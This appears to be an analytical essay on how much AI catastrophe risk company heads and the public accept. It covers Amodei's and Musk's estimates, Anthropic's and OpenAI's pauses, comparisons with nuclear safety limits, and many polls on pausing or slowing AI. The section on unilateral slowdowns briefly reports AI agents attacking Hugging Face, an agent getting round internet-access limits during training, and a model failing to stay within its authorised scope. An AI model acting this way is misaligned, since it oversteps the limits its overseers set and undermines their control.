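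Amodei's own account is close to the last row of the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build the technology. He says Anthropic can lower the total risk compared with a world without it, by showing that careful practices are possible and pushing rivals to copy them. For instance, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

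He also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is consistent with his 25%, which is a forecast of what the whole world will do, because "very small" describes what careful builders could achieve. Treating the 25% as the risk he accepts ignores this distinction.

Musk's reasons are different and come closer to accepting the risk. At the Abundance Summit he argued that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". Combined with his estimate, that implies he would tolerate a risk of at least 10% to 20% for the benefits he has in mind. In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that AI wouldn't turn out well, and would at least like to be alive to see it. Even this is ambiguous, because being reconciled to something can mean thinking it will happen anyway, but he wasn't claiming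 to make the world safer by taking part.

### Where a one-point advantage comes from

The head in the example continues because of a difference of one percentage point between two guesses. It helps to see what she has to believe to get it. Suppose her company has a one-in-three chance of being first to build superintelligence, and that the risk is 18% if it wins and 21% if a rival does. The total is then

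⅓ × 18% + ⅔ × 21% = 20%

If she stops, a rival certainly wins and the risk is 21%. Her case for continuing therefore holds only if her company is likely enough to win and a few percentage points safer than its rivals. Nobody has measured its chance of winning or the difference in safety.

Her company may also make its rivals hurry. If their haste raises the risk under a rival from 21% to 23%, the total risk with her company in the race becomes 21.3%, so she now adds to the danger. An increase of 1.5 points would cancel her advantage. Amodei writes that his strategy works better from the front but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be safe. He thinks the strategy is justified only if one believes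 that good management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he doesn't believe this.

How much risk a company head has accepted also depends on whether we count from the company's founding or from today. Suppose the risk would have been 15% if the company had never existed, but its entry sped up the race, so the risk is now 20% if it continues and 21% if it quits. Continuing lowers the risk by one point, but founding the company raised it by five. A founder could truthfully say that quitting today would make things worse and still have accepted a large extra risk when she started the company.

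Her belief is also convenient, because acting on it would make her rich and famous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors of a $30 trillion market. Karpf's point matters even if Amodei is sincere, because an honest person can also overrate how careful his own company is. But a convenient belief can be true, and as long as the same act serves both safety and profit, Amodei's conduct can't show which one motivated him.

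Even if a company head's estimate is correct, other people haven't consented to the risk. Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". That accusation loses some force if continuing lowers the risk, because stopping would then expose people to a greater risk that they didn't agree to either. It still applies fully to a head who adds to the danger. At present, the heads decide for themselves which case applies.

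In late 2026, writers on AI risk debated whether AI companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. The blogger Scott Alexander, who coined the name, supports a worldwide pause but opposes telling the more safety-minded companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. He argues that without a worldwide agreement, humanity's chances depend on those companies still being in the race. This applies the reasoning in the 21% row of the table to a whole movement. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), arguing that people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. Under his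 rule, a company head's decision would not depend on her estimate of what her rivals would do.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Company heads' actions are better evidence of the risk they will accept when the safer choice is less profitable, and several such cases arose in 2026. A head who continues only because rivals would take over should slow down readily if they do too, but less if she would be acting alone.

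In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more capable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who said the new version abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dropping the pledge fits both a belief that stopping alone would make things worse and a wish to keep earning money. It counts against a plan to build now and stop later, because the pledge was the most public reason to expect that Anthropic would stop. Amodei still says the company would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that leaves the decision to his own judgement.

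By June Anthropic was backing a pause on the condition that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports its argument that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to others. OpenAI said in the same week that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A head in the 21% row would take either position. Both also commit the companies to little, since a company that promises to stop when everyone else does may never have to. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that Anthropic's call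 was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

OpenAI has slowed down unilaterally. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September it paused other work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

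These pauses are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI will give up time and sales, without waiting for rivals, when its systems visibly misbehave. They are much weaker evidence of how much extinction risk it would accept, because each followed a particular failure, and a company worried only about lawsuits and break-ins would also have had reason to pause. A pause of weeks also doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the danger took years to fix.

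Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), came out on 12 September and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the access of an employee, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators at OpenAI as well, while Musk endorsed the essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support and that President Trump rejected a slowdown. Altman's promise of evaluators is a real but modest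 concession. His agreement about pace required almost nothing of him while the government refused to organise a slowdown.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, gives the clearest numbers. He wants a law that would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will unilaterally wait 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Its unilateral wait is between 16% and 23% of the wait it wants for everyone. The marginal argument implies such a gap, and this is about the only case where a company has put figures on both choices. But no law yet requires the longer wait, so the 60 to 90 days remains a stated preference.

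Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurd. He calculates that if an AI nobody can stop is six model generations away, waiting 14 days for each generation would extend humanity's survival by 84 days.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of caution than a pause after an accident. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company had already told investors in October of a delay of "more than a month".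 Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for other reasons.

How fast a company head chooses to move can reveal more about their tolerance for risk than whether they build or quit. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work on safety could "greatly reduce" the risk. Suppose one extra year would cut it from 20% to 15%. At that rate, six weeks would cut the risk by about 0.6 points, and each further week by about 0.1 points, or 8 million expected deaths. A head who believed this and still declined to wait a seventh week would have to think either that waiting would add at least 0.1 points of risk by letting a less careful rival get ahead, or that something other than safety justified the extra risk. This rate is hypothetical, and Amodei hasn't published one. If a head did, readers could estimate how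 much risk reduction they gave up with each decision about timing.

Amodei's comments about a world without the race are better evidence of his risk tolerance than any of the delays. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so his objection doesn't rest only on what rivals would do. He cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, as well as the danger of authoritarian states developing it first. So he would apparently accept some risk even if a pause could hold, provided that careful work had made the risk very small.

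### Limits in other industries

None of the heads quoted here has given a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Amodei's "very small" and Musk's "outweighs" come closest to stating a tolerance, but neither man has said what would make him give up the benefits.

Other industries do have such limits, and critics compare the company heads' risk estimates with them. Axios notes that inside an AI company a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

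Hubinger's figure allows a rough calculation, because it has a time span. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

A 1% yearly risk is about 100 times the American limit for core damage in a reactor and about 10,000 times the limit for a large radioactive release. Musk's answer to Cruz works out to between 1% and 4.4% a year. The gap is smaller if one compares the whole AI industry with the whole nuclear industry, since 100 reactors at the limit would together have about a 1% yearly chance of core damage. But core damage kills few people or none, and Hubinger was talking about a risk of killing everyone.

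Critics who compare Hubinger's 10% with the nuclear limits have a stronger case against governments than against AI companies. The nuclear limits apply to the risk that an operator creates, whereas the 10% covers the risk from all AI companies together. A company head can reply that her own firm adds little to that risk, or reduces it. An aircraft maker couldn't use that defence, because a regulator can ground its planes and its rivals' planes on the same day, and passengers can stay at home. No AI company can stop its rivals, but governments could set a limit for all of them at once.

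## Asking about pauses, slowdowns and regulation

Most of the evidence a government could use to judge how much AI risk voters will accept comes from polls about policy. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they would support a pause, a slowdown or new rules. The size of the majority for restriction depends heavily on the alternatives offered, so a large majority is a weaker sign that people will tolerate very little risk than readers tend to assume. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between banning AI systems more powerful than today's and not regulating AI at all. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures.

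### Polls on a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. YouGov soon asked Americans about a pause, using three different wordings, and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a similar question in April, 51% were in favour, 25% were against, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

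One of YouGov's wordings mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. To avoid hinting at the answer it hoped for, Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. It suggests that this more neutral wording may explain the lower support. That is plausible, but another of YouGov's wordings also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still favoured the pause.

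In January 2023 Monmouth University asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities used almost the same wording three months later and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. The two pollsters used different samples, which can matter as much as wording.

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 396 registered American voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023 for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. They asked whether we should respond to the risks from advanced AI by accelerating progress, maintaining its current rate, slowing it down, or pausing it indefinitely. Voters were much more likely than the experts to want AI slowed or paused. The Transformative Futures Institute, a nonprofit in Kansas, paid for the study.

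Two features of that survey probably pushed answers towards caution. Respondents had just rated the likelihood and impact of 18 ways AI could go wrong, including terrorist attacks and human extinction, and hadn't rated any benefits. The question also presented the speed of AI development as a way of dealing with risk. Both groups saw the same questions, so neither feature easily explains the gap between them, but we can't tell from the voters' answers how fast they would want AI to develop if they had first been reminded of benefits such as cancer cures. After weighting, the voter sample was also equivalent to only about 141 people, which gives a margin of error of around eight points.

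The only pause offered in that survey was indefinite, so voters who wanted a short one had no good option. The first SARA survey, in early 2024, asked Australians about a six-month pause instead, and about two thirds supported it. Only four in ten respondents supported the development of AI, and three in ten opposed it.

Support for a pause in the United States was similar in 2025. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults from 30 July to 4 August and reported the results in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The question described some experts' proposal for a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". Of the respondents, 36% strongly favoured the pause, 31% somewhat favoured it, 11% somewhat opposed it, 5% strongly opposed it and 17% were not sure.

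The Future of Life Institute commissioned its own poll that autumn from Bryson Gillette, a public relations firm, which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

The table compares the polls that published support and opposition for a pause or a temporary ban. The last two rows are from the same sample.

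| Poll | Date | Proposal | For | Against | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Spring 2023 | Pause, with a short statement of opposition | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Pause, with some leaders for and others against | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | Pause until stronger regulations exist | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Ban until systems are proven safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
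| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |

### How one public can give two majorities

The last two rows are consistent, because a voter can sensibly prefer a ban to no regulation but still prefer mandatory safety measures to a ban. Only 21% preferred the ban to safety measures, so at least 42% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but not over safety measures. Up to 13% of the sample may have become unsure, so at least 29% switched to mandatory safety measures.

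An invented public of 100 voters shows how this works. Each voter ranks three policies: a pause, development under rules, and development without rules.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pause | Rules | No rules |
| 45 | Rules | Pause | No rules |
| 25 | Rules | No rules | Pause |
| 10 | No rules | Rules | Pause |

If one pollster asks voters to choose between a pause and no rules, 65 choose the pause (the first two rows). If another asks them to choose between a pause and rules, 80 choose rules. The first pollster could truthfully report that about two thirds of the public back a pause, and the second that four fifths would rather continue with rules. If a pollster offers all three policies, 70 voters choose rules, 20 choose a pause and 10 choose no rules.

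The result depends on the 45 voters who rank a pause second. If a pollster asks only "Do you support a pause?", those voters have to guess what would happen without one. In 2023 the United States had few rules for AI, so many people could reasonably have assumed the alternative was no rules at all.

These voters' answers are also consistent with a fixed risk tolerance. Suppose one of them would accept up to a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for AI's benefits, and thinks the chance is 10% without rules and 0.5% with them. She prefers a pause to no rules because 10% is above her limit, and she prefers rules to a pause because 0.5% is within it and the benefits arrive sooner. If news of an accident convinces her that rules would cut the chance only to 5%, she will switch to the pause, although her tolerance is still 1%. A poll on policy therefore measures both how much risk people will accept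 and how effective they think rules would be.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) described mandatory safety measures in a way that made it easy to believe they would work. AI models would need guardrails that stop people from using them to make bioweapons and keep the AI from escaping human control. A voter who accepts that description has little reason to choose the ban, because she can have protection from catastrophe and still get new AI systems. Support for the safety measures might be lower if the description added that nobody yet knows how to guarantee human control.

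The same thing happened when the institute asked about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centre. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which about two thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States. If some of those people were picturing unregulated data centres, a promise of rules might change their minds.

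### Agreeing with whatever is offered

People often agree with any proposal that sounds reasonable, especially when they don't have to choose between proposals. In Bryson Gillette's poll, respondents rated each approach to AI separately. Nearly three quarters supported slow, regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third must have supported both, although the two can't happen at the same time. Some may have meant a pause now and slow development later, but that doesn't explain the answers of respondents who work in AI. Among them, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

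The AI Policy Institute's agree-or-disagree questions produced its largest majorities. Some 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Only 8% disagreed with the second statement, but only 21% of the same voters preferred the ban on any system more powerful than today's to safety measures. These answers don't strictly conflict, because many people may not think of such systems as smarter than humans. But much of the 82% must like the principle of control but prefer a milder way to achieve it than a halt.

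A pollster could estimate how much people's tendency to agree with any statement affects the result by reversing the statement for a random half of the sample, such as "AI companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans while they are still learning how to control it." If 82% agree with the original, at least 82% should disagree with the reversal. A much lower figure would mean that some people would agree with either version.

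### Choosing the middle

When a list of options runs from one extreme to another, people without a firm view tend to choose something in between because it seems safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing AI. Most wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Respondents may have thought it through and preferred slowing down because it keeps some of the benefits. Some may also have chosen it because it was the middle option between carrying on and stopping.

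The AI Policy Institute's results are less open to this doubt, because its respondents compared policies two at a time, with no middle option. Mandatory safety measures still won both comparisons they were in. Respondents could have noticed by the last question that safety measures lay between the other two policies, so the design reduces the bias toward the middle option but doesn't eliminate it.

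A pollster can test for this by moving the ends of the list. Half of a sample could choose between speeding up, carrying on, slowing down and stopping, and the other half between carrying on, slowing down, stopping for a year and stopping for good. If "slow down" loses many supporters to the one-year stop in the second list, some of its support in the first came from people who wanted a short pause and weren't offered one, or who wanted to avoid the options at the ends.

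### Costs that the question leaves out

Few people would turn down extra safety if it had no downsides. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the questions comparing a ban, safety measures and no regulation describe only the policies. They don't mention slower medical progress, higher prices or competition from China, so a voter could fairly conclude that the rules had no downsides.

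Other questions in the survey did include objections, and support for the proposals in those questions was mostly lower. After a warning from opponents about red tape and slower innovation, 65% supported a formal safety review before release and 19% opposed it. Government testing had 59% support and 23% opposition after critics said it could slow American AI development. Shared safety standards with other countries had 55% support and 26% opposition after a warning that China would carry on without restrictions. The objections may not explain these differences, because the proposals also differ. A bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies had 69% support even though the question included an objection. The institute could have isolated the effect of the objections by showing them to a random half of the sample.

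Some pollsters name a drawback for each option. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% of the 2,123 adults in the May 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23% preferred rapid progress despite the mistakes. The only drawback given for caution was "slower progress", which doesn't tell respondents what they would lose. Respondents may also have been thinking of products that don't work properly rather than catastrophes. The question was about how companies should work, not whether AI was moving too fast, so the AURN News headline, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, makes a different claim.

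In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that about eight in ten chose careful development. This suggests that mentioning China doesn't sway most voters by itself, though "careful" is an easy word to agree with, and the question didn't say that being careful would mean falling behind. SARA's question was clearer about the downside, a 10-year wait for advanced AI, and 80% were still in favour.

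### Wording that favours one side or the other

The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause before it commissioned a poll about one, and the AI Policy Institute published its results under the title *The AI Safety Majority*. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and outsiders can check the AI Policy Institute's claims because it published the full wording of its poll. But whoever commissions a poll decides which options respondents choose between. A group that wants restrictions can get a large majority for almost any of them by making "no regulation" the alternative.

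A group that wants faster development could also slant a question, such as "Should the government ban new AI models, even if that delays cancer treatments and lets China take the lead?" This invented question presents the costs of a ban as certain and omits the danger the ban is meant to prevent. The group could also quote one of the AI Policy Institute's own results. Asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's "strategic advantage", and 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Supporters of export controls can read the 71% as support for restrictions, while a company that wants to build faster can read it as support for winning the race.

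News organisations tend to write more neutral questions, but they rarely ask about a specific policy. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% called it very urgent. Those answers don't show which dangers voters had in mind.

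### What "until proven safe" implies

Two of the proposals imply a level of acceptable risk without stating it. Bryson Gillette asked about a pause "until safety is proven", and the AI Policy Institute's ban would last until research proves that more powerful systems are safe. Read literally, both conditions require zero risk, which no research can prove.

Statistics can show how much evidence it takes to rule out a given risk. Suppose each trial of a system has an independent probability *p* of ending in disaster. As with yearly risks, the chance of getting through *n* trials safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is below *p*, testers need enough successful trials to push that chance down to 5%:

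(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a disaster, and ruling out a risk of one in a million would take about 3 million. No number of trials would rule out every risk. This method can't work for extinction, because one failed trial would kill everyone, so "proof" would have to come from theory, tests of smaller dangers or expert judgement. Whoever decides that the evidence is good enough is choosing an acceptable level of risk.

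Most respondents probably don't read "until safety is proven" literally. When people call a medicine "proven safe", they usually mean that it has passed its trials, and regulators approve medicines with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough. Someone with that standard in mind could support a pause and still accept a small chance of catastrophe. The poll counts that person together with someone who supports the pause because they want it to last forever.

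Bryson Gillette's questions about how AI should be developed separate these people a little better. The poll asked about "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task. 64% of adults said either that nobody should ever develop it or that companies should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% who would allow it conditionally. The 30% come closest to refusing any risk, but some may not want superhuman AI even if it were harmless. The 34% would accept some risk unless they take "safe" to mean no risk at all, and the poll doesn't show how much.

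Verasight asked about a pause that would end when stronger regulations are in place, a condition governments can meet by passing a law. Those regulations might leave a 5% chance of catastrophe or a 0.001% chance, so supporting the pause doesn't show how much risk a person would accept.

Pollsters could replace "proven safe" with numbers to find out what people mean by it. The wording below is invented, and a computer would choose the probability at random.

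> Would you support a pause on developing more powerful AI until independent experts agree that the chance of it killing everyone is below 1 in 1,000?

Other respondents would see a limit of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or one in a million, and one group would see "until independent experts agree that it is safe" instead. Support should fall as the condition gets stricter, because a stricter condition means a longer wait for AI's benefits. If 60% support the pause with a limit of 1 in 1,000, 45% with a limit of one in a million, and 59% with the word "safe", then respondents on the whole treat "safe" much as they treat 1 in 1,000. Similar support at every limit would be a sign of scope insensitivity.

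### People who have no opinion

The share of people who report no opinion depends partly on whether the pollster lets them give that answer. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September.

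| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | about 25% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | few or none |

The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both polls. "About right" and "too slow" were each about six points higher in the AP-NORC poll, where hardly anyone was unsure. Perhaps people who would have told Pew they were unsure split between those two answers when they had to choose. Opinion could also have changed in the seven months between the polls, which included the attack on Hugging Face and the industry's own calls to slow down.

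Removing undecided people can turn a narrow majority into a wide one. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 51% of respondents favoured a pause, or 67% if undecided people are excluded. Either figure is fair to use in a headline that makes clear whether undecided people are counted. The Axios Harris poll didn't offer an undecided option, so its 77% includes people who would have chosen "not sure" in another survey.

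Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that some survey answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked. One remedy is to inform respondents first. For a survey on AI policy, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) wrote a questionnaire of about 20 minutes that gives background information and arguments for and against each policy before asking for a view. The answers are likely to be better considered, but they show what people think after reading a briefing that most voters will never read. They also depend on who picks the arguments. A briefing for a question about a pause could include the risk that experts expect with and without it, and the benefits it would delay. We could then learn something from the answers about how much risk people accept.

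## Why people who fear AI catastrophe do not always back a pause

More Americans think AI might destroy humanity than want to pause its development. The London polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about both for the news organisation Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing AI. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48% wanted a pause. Another 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know.

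The 15-point difference is the smallest possible share of Americans who are worried but don't back a pause. The true share could be much larger, because the totals for the two questions don't show how the answers overlap.

### What the totals allow

Suppose everyone who wants a pause also sees at least a moderate risk. Then 48 of every 63 worried people back the pause, or 76%. At the other extreme, all of the 37% who aren't worried back it, which leaves only 11 points of support to come from the worried:

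smallest overlap = 63 + 48 − 100 = 11

Eleven out of 63 is 17%. The press accounts of the poll break down each question by 2024 vote, but not by answers to the other question, so the same calculation works for Trump and Harris voters separately.

| Group | See at least a moderate risk | Would pause | Share of the worried who back a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 63% | 48% | 17% to 76% |
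| Trump voters | 61% | 44% | 8% to 72% |
| Harris voters | 72% | 58% | 42% to 81% |

The bottom of each range is implausible, because it requires people who see little danger to be more likely to want a pause than people who see a lot. If worried Americans are at least as likely as everyone else to back a pause, then at least 48% of them do, and between 15% and 33% of all adults are worried but don't back one. Public First could replace this range with a single number by cross-tabulating the two questions.

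Even these people may not oppose a pause. The minimum of 15% could all be among the 22% who didn't know, in which case no worried person would want development to continue. It is also possible that all of the 31% who want it to continue are worried, which would be about half of the worried.

The size of the gap also depends on how much risk someone must see to count as worried. Only 37% saw a significant risk or near-certain destruction, and all of them may have backed the pause.

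### A pause because AI is "good enough"

The question's wording may have reduced support for a pause. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, respondents could say either that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Someone who fears catastrophe but finds today's AI useless would have to call it good enough in order to choose the pause.

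Respondents also couldn't choose to slow down. Quinnipiac University offered that choice in a national poll it published on 30 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, 73% in all. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. According to the Arabic-language Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 47% said slow down for the same reason, 14% said keep the current pace and 5% said speed up.

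The bounds on these answers are much more informative.

| Proposal | Support among all adults | Share of the 73% who must or could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | 4% to 41% |
| Stop or slow down | 77% | 68% to 100% |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 81% to 100% |

So most people who were concerned about human survival didn't choose to stop AI development, but at least two thirds of them wanted it stopped or slowed. However, Quinnipiac's "somewhat concerned" is a weak level of fear, and slower development was the only downside mentioned in its question about standards.

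### The same question in six countries

Public First asked the same questions in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany, surveying 12,407 adults in total, including the Americans. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, between 45.1% and 50.8% wanted a pause, and between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted to continue, according to the Ukrainian-language IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany.

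These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. The 63% of Americans who see at least a moderate risk don't necessarily think there is a 63% chance of destruction, and IRTAFAX warns against treating the results as a scientific estimate. "Moderate" has no number either, so two people who both see a moderate risk and want development to continue may have accepted very different risks.

The gap is probably not specific to American politics, since results were similar in six countries, but all six are rich and Western. People in other countries may fear AI less. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries.

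### Losing to other countries

People who fear catastrophe might still oppose a pause because they expect China or another rival to keep developing AI. Public First asked whether people would accept their country falling behind in exchange for developing AI more responsibly and safely. Among Americans, 43% would accept that and 37% would rather take risks to keep the lead.

Since 37% is more than the 31% who want development to continue, fear of rivals could explain why all of them do. However, at least 5% of adults back a pause without saying they would accept falling behind. Perhaps they think America would keep its lead despite a pause, or that other countries would pause too, since the pause question didn't mention other countries.

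If fear of rivals were the main reason for opposing a pause, support for one should be much higher in countries that are more willing to fall behind. The French technology site Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that 42.6% of French adults would accept falling behind, compared with about 53% of British adults. Yet support for a pause was 48.3% in France and 50.8% in Britain, a difference of less than three points. Two countries can differ in many other ways, but this is a small effect for an explanation that politicians use so often.

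Fear of falling behind in the AI race matters more to some groups than others. In France, 50.3% of men would take risks to stay in the race, compared with 31% of women. Nearly half of Trump voters said the same about the United States. CBS News also cites competition with China as a reason few Americans want to stop AI development.

But people who want to compete don't necessarily want to take risks to do it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, and 81% said safety should come before staying ahead, so at least half of adults said both. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important goal for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most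 Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

A pause that rivals also observed would remove this objection, but it would require an international agreement. Balara reports that in May 2026 registered voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. Many voters may therefore think a pause by America alone is dangerous and also dislike the kind of agreement that would make a pause safer.

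### Who would run it

In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much. At least 64% of the people concerned about human survival must be among that 74%. Distrust of company leaders seems more likely to increase support for a pause than to reduce it. It would reduce support only among people who expect the companies to run the pause themselves.

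Distrust of governments is a better explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times, 67% of Americans disapprove of how President Trump is handling AI, and few think either party would handle it better. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A voter who wants her state to regulate AI could oppose a pause run by the White House even if she thinks the danger is real.

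People who distrust the government still seem to want it to regulate AI more. In March 2026, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. If the public simply doubted the government's competence, it would presumably be less keen on more regulation. Distrust could still be a reason to oppose the strongest measures.

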